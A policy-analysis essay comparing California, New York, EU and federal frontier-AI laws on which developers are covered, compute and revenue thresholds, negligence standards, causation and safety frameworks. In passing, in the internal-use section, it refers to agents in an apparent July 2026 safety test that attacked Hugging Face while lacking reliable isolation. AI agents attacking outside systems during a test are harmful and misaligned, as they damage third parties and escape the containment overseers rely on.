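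In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Amendments in September raised it to $500 million but, in return, kept some basic duties for companies below that figure. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes this as a two-tier system. AB 1 would replace California's revenue test with a spending test, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026).

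The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers only developers that meet both a revenue limit and a spending limit. These limits look high partly because they are three-year totals. The lower tier averages $17 million of revenue and $333 million of spending a year, and the upper tier averages $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. AB 1's spending limit is less than a third of the federal bill's lower spending limit.

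The periods matter for companies that grow quickly. Suppose a developer's revenue rises from $100 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028. SB 53 is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so the developer stays in the lighter class until January 2029. The FRONTIER Act uses the totals on the first day of every month, so the same company could enter a higher tier partway through 2028. A developer that spent $1 billion in one year would still meet the spending limit for most of the following two years, even if it stopped building models.

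SB 53 and the July text of the federal bill both combine a company's figures with those of its affiliates, so that a parent company can't avoid the limits by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. SB 53 counts anyone who controls the developer "directly or indirectly". The federal text mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, that would leave out a parent that owns its laboratory directly, which is probably a drafting mistake.

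### Three invented companies

Suppose that three companies offer their models in the EU and in all three states, and that 10^18 operations cost $1.

- A giant earns $100 billion a year and spends $30 billion a year on AI. Its largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $500 million.
- A funded laboratory has raised $4 billion from investors. It has spent $2 billion on AI development in three years, including $900 million last year, and earned $30 million in total. Its model took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $200 million in compute.
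- A distiller earns $800 million a year and spends $150 million a year on AI. It trained its model on the outputs of another company's frontier model, using 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $30 million. The result is nearly as capable as the original.

| Law or bill | Giant | Funded laboratory | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
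| RAISE Act, as first passed | Covered | Covered | Not covered, although its model counts as a frontier model |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Heavier duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Heavier duties | Probably as in California | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large developer | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Not covered |
| AB 1 | Heaviest duties | Heaviest duties | Not covered, unless the bill also changes the compute limit |

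Every text covers the giant. The funded laboratory shows why revenue is a weak test. Its model is twice the size threshold for a frontier model, and it has enough money for safety staff and audits, but SB 53 gives it only the basic duties because it has hardly any customers and its revenue is too low. The FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer on spending alone, since its $2 billion is double the spending limit, but its revenue is $20 million below the revenue limit.

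That revenue floor is hard to justify as a measure of risk because a model can do damage before it earns anything, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The floor might protect nonprofit and academic projects, but few of those spend $1 billion on AI in three years. A laboratory could also choose to stay below the floor for years if its investors were willing to wait for a product.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, has a size requirement that a company would meet by passing any two of four tests: a valuation above $10 billion with AI as a substantial part of the business, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development, or more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products. The funded laboratory passes on capital raised and research spending. Companies would find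 this requirement harder to avoid by rearranging one part of their accounts, though private companies' valuations can be uncertain and change quickly.

None of the American texts covers the distiller, even though its revenue is well above SB 53's limit. They all require a company to meet a compute threshold before its size matters, and the distiller used less than a third of the required amount. SB 1047 would have covered the distiller if it had used the same 3 × 10^25 operations and $30 million to fine-tune an open frontier model, even though the two products might be equally dangerous.

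New York's abandoned distillation rule would not have covered this company either. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the original law applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. At $30 million each, the company would have had to train four such models to pass that threshold.

The original RAISE Act's rule on distilled models would have mattered more for large companies, which often distill a flagship model into smaller versions that are cheaper to run. Each version that cost more than $5 million in compute would itself have been a frontier model, with the duties that follow. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a distilled version trained with less than 10^26 operations is probably not a frontier model, unless it counts as a modification of the flagship.

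### Is compute becoming a worse proxy?

Critics of compute limits argue that the link between training compute and danger is loosening. Some of their points are stronger than others.

No fixed compute limit can stay right for long, because frontier training runs keep growing and algorithms keep improving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed limit soon covers models far behind the leaders, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a later model can match an earlier leader's abilities with less computation and fall below the limit.

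Distillation is the clearest way for a capable model to have a low compute total, because the smaller model's total excludes the computation that produced the original model's abilities. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small organizations can build highly influential and possibly risky models. They use this example to argue against limits based on company size, but it also suggests that compute limits set at the level of the biggest spenders could miss such models.

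The growth of later training is a weaker objection, at least to the American laws. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, criticize early rules that relied on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, because reinforcement learning has become relatively more important. The American compute totals already include later training, but a model may still cross the limit months after its first release, and accounting for text and feedback that other models supply remains a problem.

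Inference scaling, such as having a model try many times and keeping its best answer, is harder to account for in a limit on training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses much more computation per answer. Such a model would fall below even the EU limit.

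The figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. A hundredfold saving may be realistic for problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding a software flaw, but less so for tasks where extra attempts do little to make up for missing knowledge. The user also pays for the extra computation on every answer, which would limit a fraudster who needs millions of cheap answers but not a group that needs one working weapon design.

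A compute limit also depends on developers reporting honestly. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari finds that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether it applied to them. Many never complied, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they should have.

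Billing records allow some checks, because cloud companies already track how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari also describes software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their work. Billing records also miss developers that own their data centers, including several of the largest, and a customer can split a training run between cloud companies. Counters built into the chips could close some of these gaps, but Ansari estimates that they still need years of development.

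Revenue is easier to verify, because accountants, auditors and tax authorities examine it. Spending falls in between. The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, even if the company spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. A company could still argue about how to divide the cost of a data center that both trains models and serves customers, which could involve billions of dollars for the largest developers.

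Lowering the compute limit would only partly answer Governor Newsom's objection about small, specialized models. The American definitions now in force or pending cover only general-purpose models, so they could exclude a model trained only to design proteins, however much compute it used. Covering that model would require a second test based on the specific danger. Brundage and colleagues consider such a test possible.

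### The defense of compute as a first filter

Few of these critics want to abandon compute limits. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should not be used alone and may work best as an easy way to find developers that deserve a closer look. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari likewise calls compute limits useful as a "pre-screen" but insufficient to govern what happens after training. Brundage and colleagues note that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for the companies that must comply.

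There are strong practical reasons to use compute to decide who is covered. Established methods exist for counting operations, the developer knows the approximate total before training, and the companies that run data centers can sometimes confirm it. No test of dangerous capabilities has all three advantages. Anyone who replaces compute with such tests has to decide which tests to trust, how much help to give the model during testing, and what to do about a company that finishes training before it learns that the law applies.

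Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with performance tests in their own definition, which counts an AI system as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. This limit moves with the technology and applies regardless of how the developer achieved the result. But if progress slowed, last year's best system would be almost as good as today's and very few others would qualify, while faster progress would bring in many more. The number of companies with duties would then depend on the pace of research as well as on how dangerous their models were.

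However, the American laws mix the roles of a first filter and a final test. Officials can look more closely at a harmless model that a filter covers and exempt it, but they may never examine a dangerous one that it leaves out. A filter should therefore have a low limit and be easy to apply, with a more accurate test after it. The American laws set a high compute limit and follow it with a financial test, which excludes more companies but adds no information about whether a model is dangerous.

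The EU's rules are closer to the filter these scholars describe, because their lower compute limit creates only a presumption. As Bommasani and colleagues explain, the regulator can also weigh other evidence, including test results, the size of the training data and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can issue an alert about a model that falls below the numerical limits. Our distiller is over the EU limit, but a more efficient competitor at 5 × 10^24 operations could still be covered through such an alert.

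Because of this flexibility, a developer below 10^25 can't be certain that it will stay outside the rules, and a regulator needs skilled staff to use its discretion well. At current rates of growth, a low limit also covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier. Ansari reports that one group of researchers has recommended raising the EU figure to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. That would reduce paperwork for models that are no longer remarkable, but would make the EU more dependent on alerts to find capable models trained with less compute.

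Money tests are easier to defend when they decide how much a company must do than when they decide whether its model is dangerous. SB 53 uses revenue in the first way. Bommasani and colleagues warn that ordinary measures of company size may miss important AI developers and catch big firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Combining revenue with a compute limit mostly solves the second problem, since a supermarket chain with $50 billion of sales has no duties until it trains a frontier model. It does not solve the first, as the example of the funded laboratory shows. AB 1's spending test is better than SB 53's revenue test for deciding how much a company must do, because a company that can spend $100 million a year on frontier research can probably afford some safety staff.

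### Who can change the limits

Since any number will go out of date, the power to change it matters almost as much as the number itself.

SB 1047 gave officials the most freedom to change compute limits. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to update both limits every year, and could have raised or lowered them with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. The cost limits of $100 million and $10 million would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation. Lowering the compute limit to 10^25 would therefore have brought in few additional models, because a model still had to cost more than $100 million to train.

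In SB 53, California's legislature kept the power to change the definition of a covered developer. An earlier version let the attorney general change it by regulation, but the September 2025 amendments removed that provision, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Department of Technology can still recommend changes each year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, and can propose replacing compute or revenue with another criterion, such as a measure of capability.

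The department must consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law would apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These criteria favor compute and revenue over capability tests. The department must also align its proposals with any federal definition, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. The legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may call for further legislation.

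New York would probably need a new act to change who counts as a large developer, since Morrison Foerster mentions no such power in its account of the supervising office's rulemaking. The EU's AI Act allows updates to its compute limit but, as Ansari notes, sets no automatic formula for them.

The FRONTIER Act is the most restrictive of the texts that let officials change the limits. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the limits on compute, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the limits and publish a decision on whether to raise them. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

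The bill forbids lowering the compute limit, but it also requires the Under Secretary to choose the limits that best cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms let a developer build a model with 2 × 10^25 operations that is as dangerous as today's models at 10^26, following that instruction would mean lowering the limit. Congress would have to pass another law to allow this, and states might not be able to cover the developer in the meantime, depending on how courts read the bill's preemption clause.

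One argument for letting officials only raise the limits is that it assures startups an official can't suddenly bring them under the law. Another is that frontier training runs keep growing. A less drastic way to protect small companies would be to let officials lower the compute limit but not the revenue and spending limits. The law could then cover efficient models from well-funded developers, while a startup with little money would still avoid the heavier duties.

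### What would settle the choice

The most useful evidence would come from testing many models for dangerous abilities, including distilled models and models that use a lot of compute per answer, and comparing the results with their training compute. If models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations regularly matched those above that limit at hacking or at helping with biological weapons, the American limit would be too high even for a filter. If they took a year or more to catch up, the limit would still give officials time to learn from the larger models first, and lawmakers could reasonably keep it as long as someone had the power to lower it.

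Settling the dispute over revenue and spending requires knowing how many companies have trained a frontier model and spend heavily on AI but earn less than $500 million a year. If there are none, SB 53 and AB 1 would put the same companies in the more heavily regulated class for now. The Department of Technology could count these companies in its first recommendations, due within weeks. It would have to get the spending figures from the companies, because SB 53 does not require them to publish any.

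A lower limit puts more harmless companies through audits and paperwork, while a higher one leaves more dangerous models unexamined. Even with better data, lawmakers would have to judge how to weigh these two mistakes. Under SB 53, the basic duty is to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, so covering a company by mistake does little harm. That is a reason to set a low compute limit, but a weaker one if officials could delay a model's release under the law.

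## What standard of safety the law sets

After deciding which developers to cover, legislators have to decide how safe those developers must be. They have tried four standards so far.

| Text | Key words | How a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Take "reasonable care"; no use or release "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm | It takes fewer precautions than a reasonable developer would, or releases a model that is too dangerous |
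| RAISE Act, as first passed | No deployment "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | It deploys a model that is too dangerous |
| SB 53 and the laws modeled on it | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework; make no materially false statements | It breaks its own rules or misleads the public |
| FRONTIER Act | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | Its model's catastrophic risk outweighs the expected benefits |

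Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, a court would have decided how much risk was too much. SB 53 leaves that decision to the company, which must then follow the limits it sets. The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to a licensed private verifier, who would apply a definition written by Congress.

### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Reasonable care comes from the law of negligence. People are negligent if they cause harm by failing to take a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that the state's Civil Code already makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default in common law (the rules judges have built up case by case)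 and that developers would not have to prevent every harm.

The American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the employee who looked after it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if its burden was less than the probability of the loss times the size of the loss:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so P is best read as how much the precaution lowers the probability of the loss.

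Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 3 percent to 2 percent. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year (0.01 × $1 billion). That is half its price, so a developer could reasonably leave it out. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the expected loss prevented is $100 million a year, five times the safeguard's price, and leaving it out would be negligent. The dividing line is a $2 billion disaster, where the expected loss prevented equals the safeguard's price.

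The result also depends on how long the safeguard lasts. If a single payment of $20 million bought three years of protection, the safeguard would prevent about $30 million of expected losses even in the $1 billion case, and the developer should buy it.

Applying the formula requires a dollar value for each death. At $10 million per death, 50 deaths are a loss of $500 million, so a safeguard that made them 1 percentage point less likely each year would be worth $5 million a year. If the safeguard cost more than that, the risk of a disaster just large enough to meet SB 53's definition would not justify it on its own.

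The probability is the least reliable number in this calculation. If the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $10 million a year, which is less than its $20 million yearly cost, and the developer no longer has to buy it. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so two honest experts could easily disagree about whether a developer had been negligent. They would disagree less when the safeguard is cheap and the possible loss is enormous. Against a $1 trillion disaster, the same safeguard would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance by 1 in 50,000.

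Courts seldom make this calculation. A judge usually asks the jury what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the jury can consider what others in the same trade do. Some evidence of that kind exists for AI. The committee's analysis quotes Sam Altman's testimony that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before release. A rival that tested a comparable model for a week would have had to explain why that was enough.

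But matching the rest of the industry is not a complete defense. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have received the weather warnings. Most of the industry did not supply radios either, but the court thought the precaution too obvious to leave out.

### How SB 1047 arrived at reasonable care

SB 1047 began with a stricter test, but the California Legislature amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024. Four versions show how the duty changed.

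| Version | Test | What it meant for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| March | Can the developer "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability? | It had to answer before training. If the answer was no, it had to adopt the full set of safeguards |
| April | The same test, now for a "limited duty exemption" | It could apply the test to escape most duties, or skip the test and accept them |
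| 5 June | Can the developer "provide reasonable assurance" that the model has no such capability? | It needed good evidence, but not certainty |
| August, as passed | Did the developer take "reasonable care"? | It had no exemption to claim, and a court would look at its precautions |

A model had a hazardous capability if it could help cause a disaster of the kinds listed in the bill, in a way that would be significantly harder without the model. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out. A developer that could rule out such a capability, with a margin for safety, made a "positive safety determination" and certified it under penalty of perjury.

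Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer could not train a model until it had ruled out the danger, yet could not test for the danger without training the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill required a developer only to determine whether it could rule out the danger. The committee expected that most developers could not do so before training. Those developers could still train the model if they first secured it, set up a way to shut it down, and wrote a safety protocol, SB 1047's name for a safety framework.

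The April wording in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explicitly authorized developers to determine whether a model qualified for an exemption. The bill had previously required them to make that determination.

In June, the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The old wording could be read as requiring developers to prove that something could not happen. Assurance depends on the strength of the evidence, so a developer with good test results could have met the new standard even if some doubt remained.

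In August, the standard in SB 1047 changed from a test of the model to a test of whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody could foresee every harm. Reasonable care was also the most common standard in existing tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation.

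Suppose a developer's tests find no sign that a new model can help design a nerve agent, but its staff cannot rule out that experts could bring out that ability by retraining the model. Under the March test, the developer could not make a positive safety determination and would have to apply the full safeguards. Under the June test, it might qualify for the exemption if its evidence was strong. Under the final bill, the developer would have the same duties as for any other covered model, and the dispute would be over whether its tests and safeguards were good enough.

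The August version no longer required developers to vouch that a model lacked a dangerous ability, but it also stopped them from avoiding the bill's duties by doing so. Lawmakers also removed the penalty of perjury and a provision that would have barred developers from starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have had to record specific tests before releasing a model, instead of naming them before training it.

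### Release at "unreasonable risk"

A duty of reasonable care might not stop a developer from releasing a model that remains dangerous after every reasonable precaution. The California Legislature addressed this with a separate ban. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, its developer could not release it, or use it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or complying with the law.

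SB 1047 did not define "unreasonable", but the Hand formula suggests one way to decide. Holding a model back is also a precaution, and its burden is the benefit that people lose. Suppose that after its developer has installed every sensible safeguard, a model still carries a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Releasing the model is unreasonable if it would bring $600 million of benefits a year, but might be reasonable if it would bring $5 billion. A court could still decide that some dangers are unacceptable whatever the benefit.

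The bill left unclear whether a developer would break the ban by releasing a carefully tested model that later turned out to have a dangerous ability no known test would have found. That developer would have taken reasonable care, but the ban applied whenever there "is" an unreasonable risk and did not mention what the developer knew. Although the bill did not say so, a court would probably have judged the risk by the evidence available at the time of release, since nobody can act on evidence that does not yet exist.

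New York's original law relied more heavily on banning deployment. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk and prohibited them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. It does not use the phrase "reasonable care". Its definition of "deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

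Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her first offer in the negotiations copied SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators won back a handful of stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but they did not win back the ban.

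The original law was due to take effect in March 2026, 90 days after it became law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, and Cooley confirms that it removed the ban.

The new text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps a trace of the older standard in its opening findings, which state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain why a legislature acted and may help a court interpret the law, but they do not create a duty that the attorney general can enforce.

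### A standard that the company writes

SB 1047 also required a written protocol, detailed and objective enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. SB 53 kept the idea of a checkable written protocol but dropped SB 1047's general duty of care. New York's rewritten law takes the same approach and penalizes large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks.

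Holding developers to their own safety promises makes some breaches much easier to prove, but it can penalize the safer of two companies. Suppose one developer promises 30 days of outside testing before each release and stops after 20, while another promises only to "consider" outside testing and does none. The first has broken the law, but the second apparently has not. Under a duty of reasonable care, the second would probably find its conduct harder to defend.

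Company lawyers therefore have a reason to promise as little as possible, and SB 53 sets no minimum. The ban on false statements does not prevent weak promises, since a company can make one without saying anything false.

### The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines mitigation as acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Whoever applies this test must consider both the probability and the size of the benefits and risks. The test matters mainly for very large developers, because only they would need a licensed verifier. Smaller developers above the bill's lower limits would have to publish and follow a framework, much as in SB 53.

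The test has the advantage that it could count against a model even if its developer had taken every affordable safety measure. It also takes benefits into account, so a model that greatly speeds up medical research could be allowed more risk than one that writes advertisements. But it compares a model's total benefit with its total risk, while the Hand formula compares the cost of each extra safeguard with the harm it would be expected to prevent.

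That difference can let a developer leave out a cheap and effective safeguard. Suppose a model brings $30 billion of benefits a year and carries a 2 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, $28 billion less than the benefits. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve the chance of disaster, reducing the expected loss by $1 billion, or 50 times its cost. Under the Hand formula the developer should install it, but the model passes the FRONTIER test without it.

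A more useful model would need even less protection to pass the test. With benefits of $300 billion a year, it would fail only if the yearly chance of disaster reached 300 percent, which is impossible.

The bill has other duties that might close the gap:

| Provision | Would it require the $20 million safeguard? |
|---|---|
| Published framework | Only if the framework promises it. The developer must explain how it incorporates widely accepted best practices, which might include this one |
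| Federal minimum requirements for frameworks | Possibly. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must issue them within 180 days of enactment and could include such a rule |
| Verifier's recommendations | Probably not. The report must list the corrective actions "necessary to achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation, and this model is already there |
| Federal rules on when corrective action is mandatory | Possibly. The bill leaves their content to the Under Secretary |
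| Emergency order | Only if the catastrophic risk is "present or impending" |
| State negligence law | Yes, but usually only after the disaster |

The bill's definition therefore leaves a gap, but the Under Secretary could close much of it by regulation. For instance, the minimum requirements could include adopting any safeguard whose expected benefit clearly exceeds its cost. The bill allows such a rule but does not require one, and a future Under Secretary could repeal it.

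A developer would not automatically be in breach even if its model failed the test. The section on verifiers lists no penalty for a developer that fails to reach acceptable mitigation, although its verifier could lose its license over the same failure. Congress could fix both problems by requiring developers to reach the acceptable level and also adopt every reasonable further safeguard.

State negligence law would still apply because the bill preserves generally applicable laws. A family could still argue that the developer should have spent the $20 million, and the developer could cite its verifier's approval in its defense. A state might also be able to enact a new duty of care, since that is not among the three subjects the bill reserves for federal law. But the bill protects state rules on how people use AI only if they put no substantive obligations on developers over training or release.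 A developer would probably cite that condition against any new state duty.

### Disputes over vagueness

Opponents of SB 1047 complained that developers could not tell in advance what the law required. The March draft would have required developers to incorporate "covered guidance", which included industry best practices and the standards of outside bodies. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition said it was unclear which practices and bodies would qualify, and wanted California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its own standards.

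Senator Wiener had deliberately left the definition open because it was not yet possible to spell out every guideline or name every organization that would write one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee accepted part of the criticism. It wrote that reasonableness is common in tort law, but that the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that people might struggle to interpret them. The committee wanted concrete benchmarks to guide developers and help prosecutors hold them to account. The final bill required developers only to "consider" best practices and official guidance.

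A flexible standard of reasonable care covers dangers that a list of required tests leaves out. A developer that passes every required test but ignores an employee's warning about a new kind of attack has not taken reasonable care. Drivers and doctors are held to the same standard, but they can consult thousands of earlier cases. The first AI developer to face such a suit would have almost no earlier cases to consult, and might not learn what the law required until the court ruled against it.

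Early versions of SB 1047 tried to reduce this uncertainty. The March draft would have required a new Frontier Model Division to write model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured through a hazardous capability. The August amendments removed the division and gave the job of issuing safety guidance to the Government Operations Agency. They also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so misjudging reasonable care would not by itself have led to a penalty. Calvin presented this limit as an answer to concerns about premature enforcement.

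Some in the industry thought the bill would make the law less vague. Dario Amodei's letter about the revised bill listed "clarifying the standard of care" among its advantages, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Without the bill, developers would still have owed reasonable care under ordinary law, but they would have had less guidance about what that meant for them.

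The FRONTIER Act's definition is harder to apply than negligence. It does not specify what counts as a benefit, how many years of benefits to count, or how to weigh profits and convenience against deaths. The developer and its customers would receive many of the benefits, while strangers would bear much of the risk. A verifier could reach almost any conclusion by changing its forecast of how useful the model will be. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and those rules would probably define the standard more than the statute does.

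### Disputes over causation

These laws also need a rule for when a developer is responsible for other people's misuse of its model. SB 1047 covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled". According to Calvin, the August amendments clarified that if a criminal modifies a safe model into a dangerous one, the original developer did not cause or materially enable the harm if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

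New York's original law had a more detailed test. A developer was responsible for harm that another person inflicted only if three things were true:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

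Suppose criminals use a model to write software that shuts down a port and causes $2 billion of damage. They had tried and failed for months before the model found the flaw they needed, so its help was probably a substantial factor in the damage. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model could find such flaws, the developer could have foreseen this use. It could also have prevented the damage if a filter its competitors already used would have blocked the request. The case against the developer would be much weaker if a free model from another company had offered the same help, or if the criminals had bypassed the filter with a method nobody had seen before.

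This New York test concerned the definition of critical harm and applied only when a human came between the model and the harm. The attorney general could sue before a disaster happened, because deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk was enough to violate the ban on deployment.

Under SB 1047, most civil penalties also required a link between the violation and the result. If a developer had skipped a hacking test and criminals then attacked the port, the state would have had to prove both that the model helped them and that the missing test mattered, for example because the results would have led a careful company to add the filter. The state could have avoided this problem by acting while the threat was still imminent.

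To make such cases easier to prove, the California Legislature required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to it. Developers might have done this with logs and identifying marks, which would have shown which model the criminals used but not whether the criminals could have caused the harm without it.

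Under SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, the attorney general can act on a broken promise without proving that it hurt anyone. But a developer still has to consider causation earlier, when it assesses its models, because a risk counts as catastrophic only if the developer's activities could "materially contribute" to a disaster. The developer has to estimate how much its model would add to what an attacker can already do. An overconfident estimate could leave a serious danger out of the assessment, and the attorney general might find it hard to prove the estimate wrong before any harm occurred.

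### Is following a framework evidence of care?

A developer that publishes a framework and follows it will want a court to treat this as proof of care. SB 1047 made four considerations "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
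- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks

The court would have considered both the quality of a company's protocol and whether the company followed it, so perfect compliance with a weak protocol would not have protected a company. Nor would a company with a strict protocol automatically have been negligent if it missed one step. The comparison with other developers gave each company a reason to keep up with its most careful competitor, although it would have helped less if all of them had been careless.

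Developers would prefer a guarantee of legal protection if they follow a good framework, because they would know where they stood and would have a strong reason to write one. But the company writes the framework itself, and only it knows how well some of the safeguards work. Guaranteed protection would also remove any reason to act on a danger that appeared after publication. California's SB 813 raised the same problem with outside certificates, and lawmakers reduced the certificates' effect from a near-complete defense to one piece of evidence.

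SB 1047 went further in making developers examine their own protocols. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement assessing the risk that compliance with the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. The statement would have been strong evidence against a company that did nothing about a serious weakness the officer had described. If the officer found no weakness and one came to light later, lawyers would have asked how thoroughly the company had checked.

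The newer laws do not list considerations of this kind, so how much a framework counts in court depends on ordinary negligence law. Under New York's law, the new duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other law or limit anyone's existing rights. A developer can therefore follow its framework fully and still lose a negligence suit. The framework may even help the plaintiff, because a company that published a threshold for dangerous hacking ability cannot easily claim that it never foresaw the danger. That gives developers another reason to write in general terms, unless courts also give them real credit for being specific.

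The middle position in SB 1047 seems the most defensible because it rewarded a good framework without letting the company alone decide in advance how much care it owed others.

### Assessing risk before internal use

A standard of care must also specify when it begins to apply, since a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company manages the risks of internal use, but lets the company decide when to assess them. California's AB 1 would require an assessment of catastrophic risk before internal use begins.

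SB 1047 contained a similar duty, with an exception for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. It also required the developer to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

The exception for evaluation would have mattered in July 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a safety test. OpenAI could have argued that it did not yet have to complete an assessment. California could have replied that running tens of thousands of agents without reliable isolation was not a *reasonable* evaluation. The separate duties that applied before training, including cybersecurity and reasonable care, had no such exception. AB 1 has the same drafting problem, since a developer has to run a model to learn what it can do. The bill could let testing begin before the full assessment is complete, but require a shorter check of the test's containment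 first.

A duty to assess does not by itself limit how much risk a company may take. A developer that found a serious danger could satisfy the duty and still use the model. Lawyers for anyone the model harmed would then have access to the developer's report, and under AB 1 the state could also consider an emergency order.

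## What the first year of California's law has shown

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first eleven months provide the earliest evidence on whether a duty to disclose makes developers more careful. Anyone can read the companies' safety frameworks, but much less is known about their incident reports and assessments of internal use, which go to a state office that keeps them confidential.

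### How the frameworks have changed

Before SB 53, twelve developers had published safety frameworks following an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The law added a duty to follow the framework and to justify any material change within 30 days, so its effects should appear mainly in how companies revise their frameworks and whether they follow them.

Seven of the twelve developers had issued more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) split each earlier version into individual commitments and recorded whether the next version strengthened, weakened or removed each one. A change was material if it altered, for example, what a test covers, the threshold that triggers a safeguard, or what the company must do after a bad result. Zhu then checked whether the company's explanation of the revision would have told a reader that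 a given commitment had changed, and in which direction.

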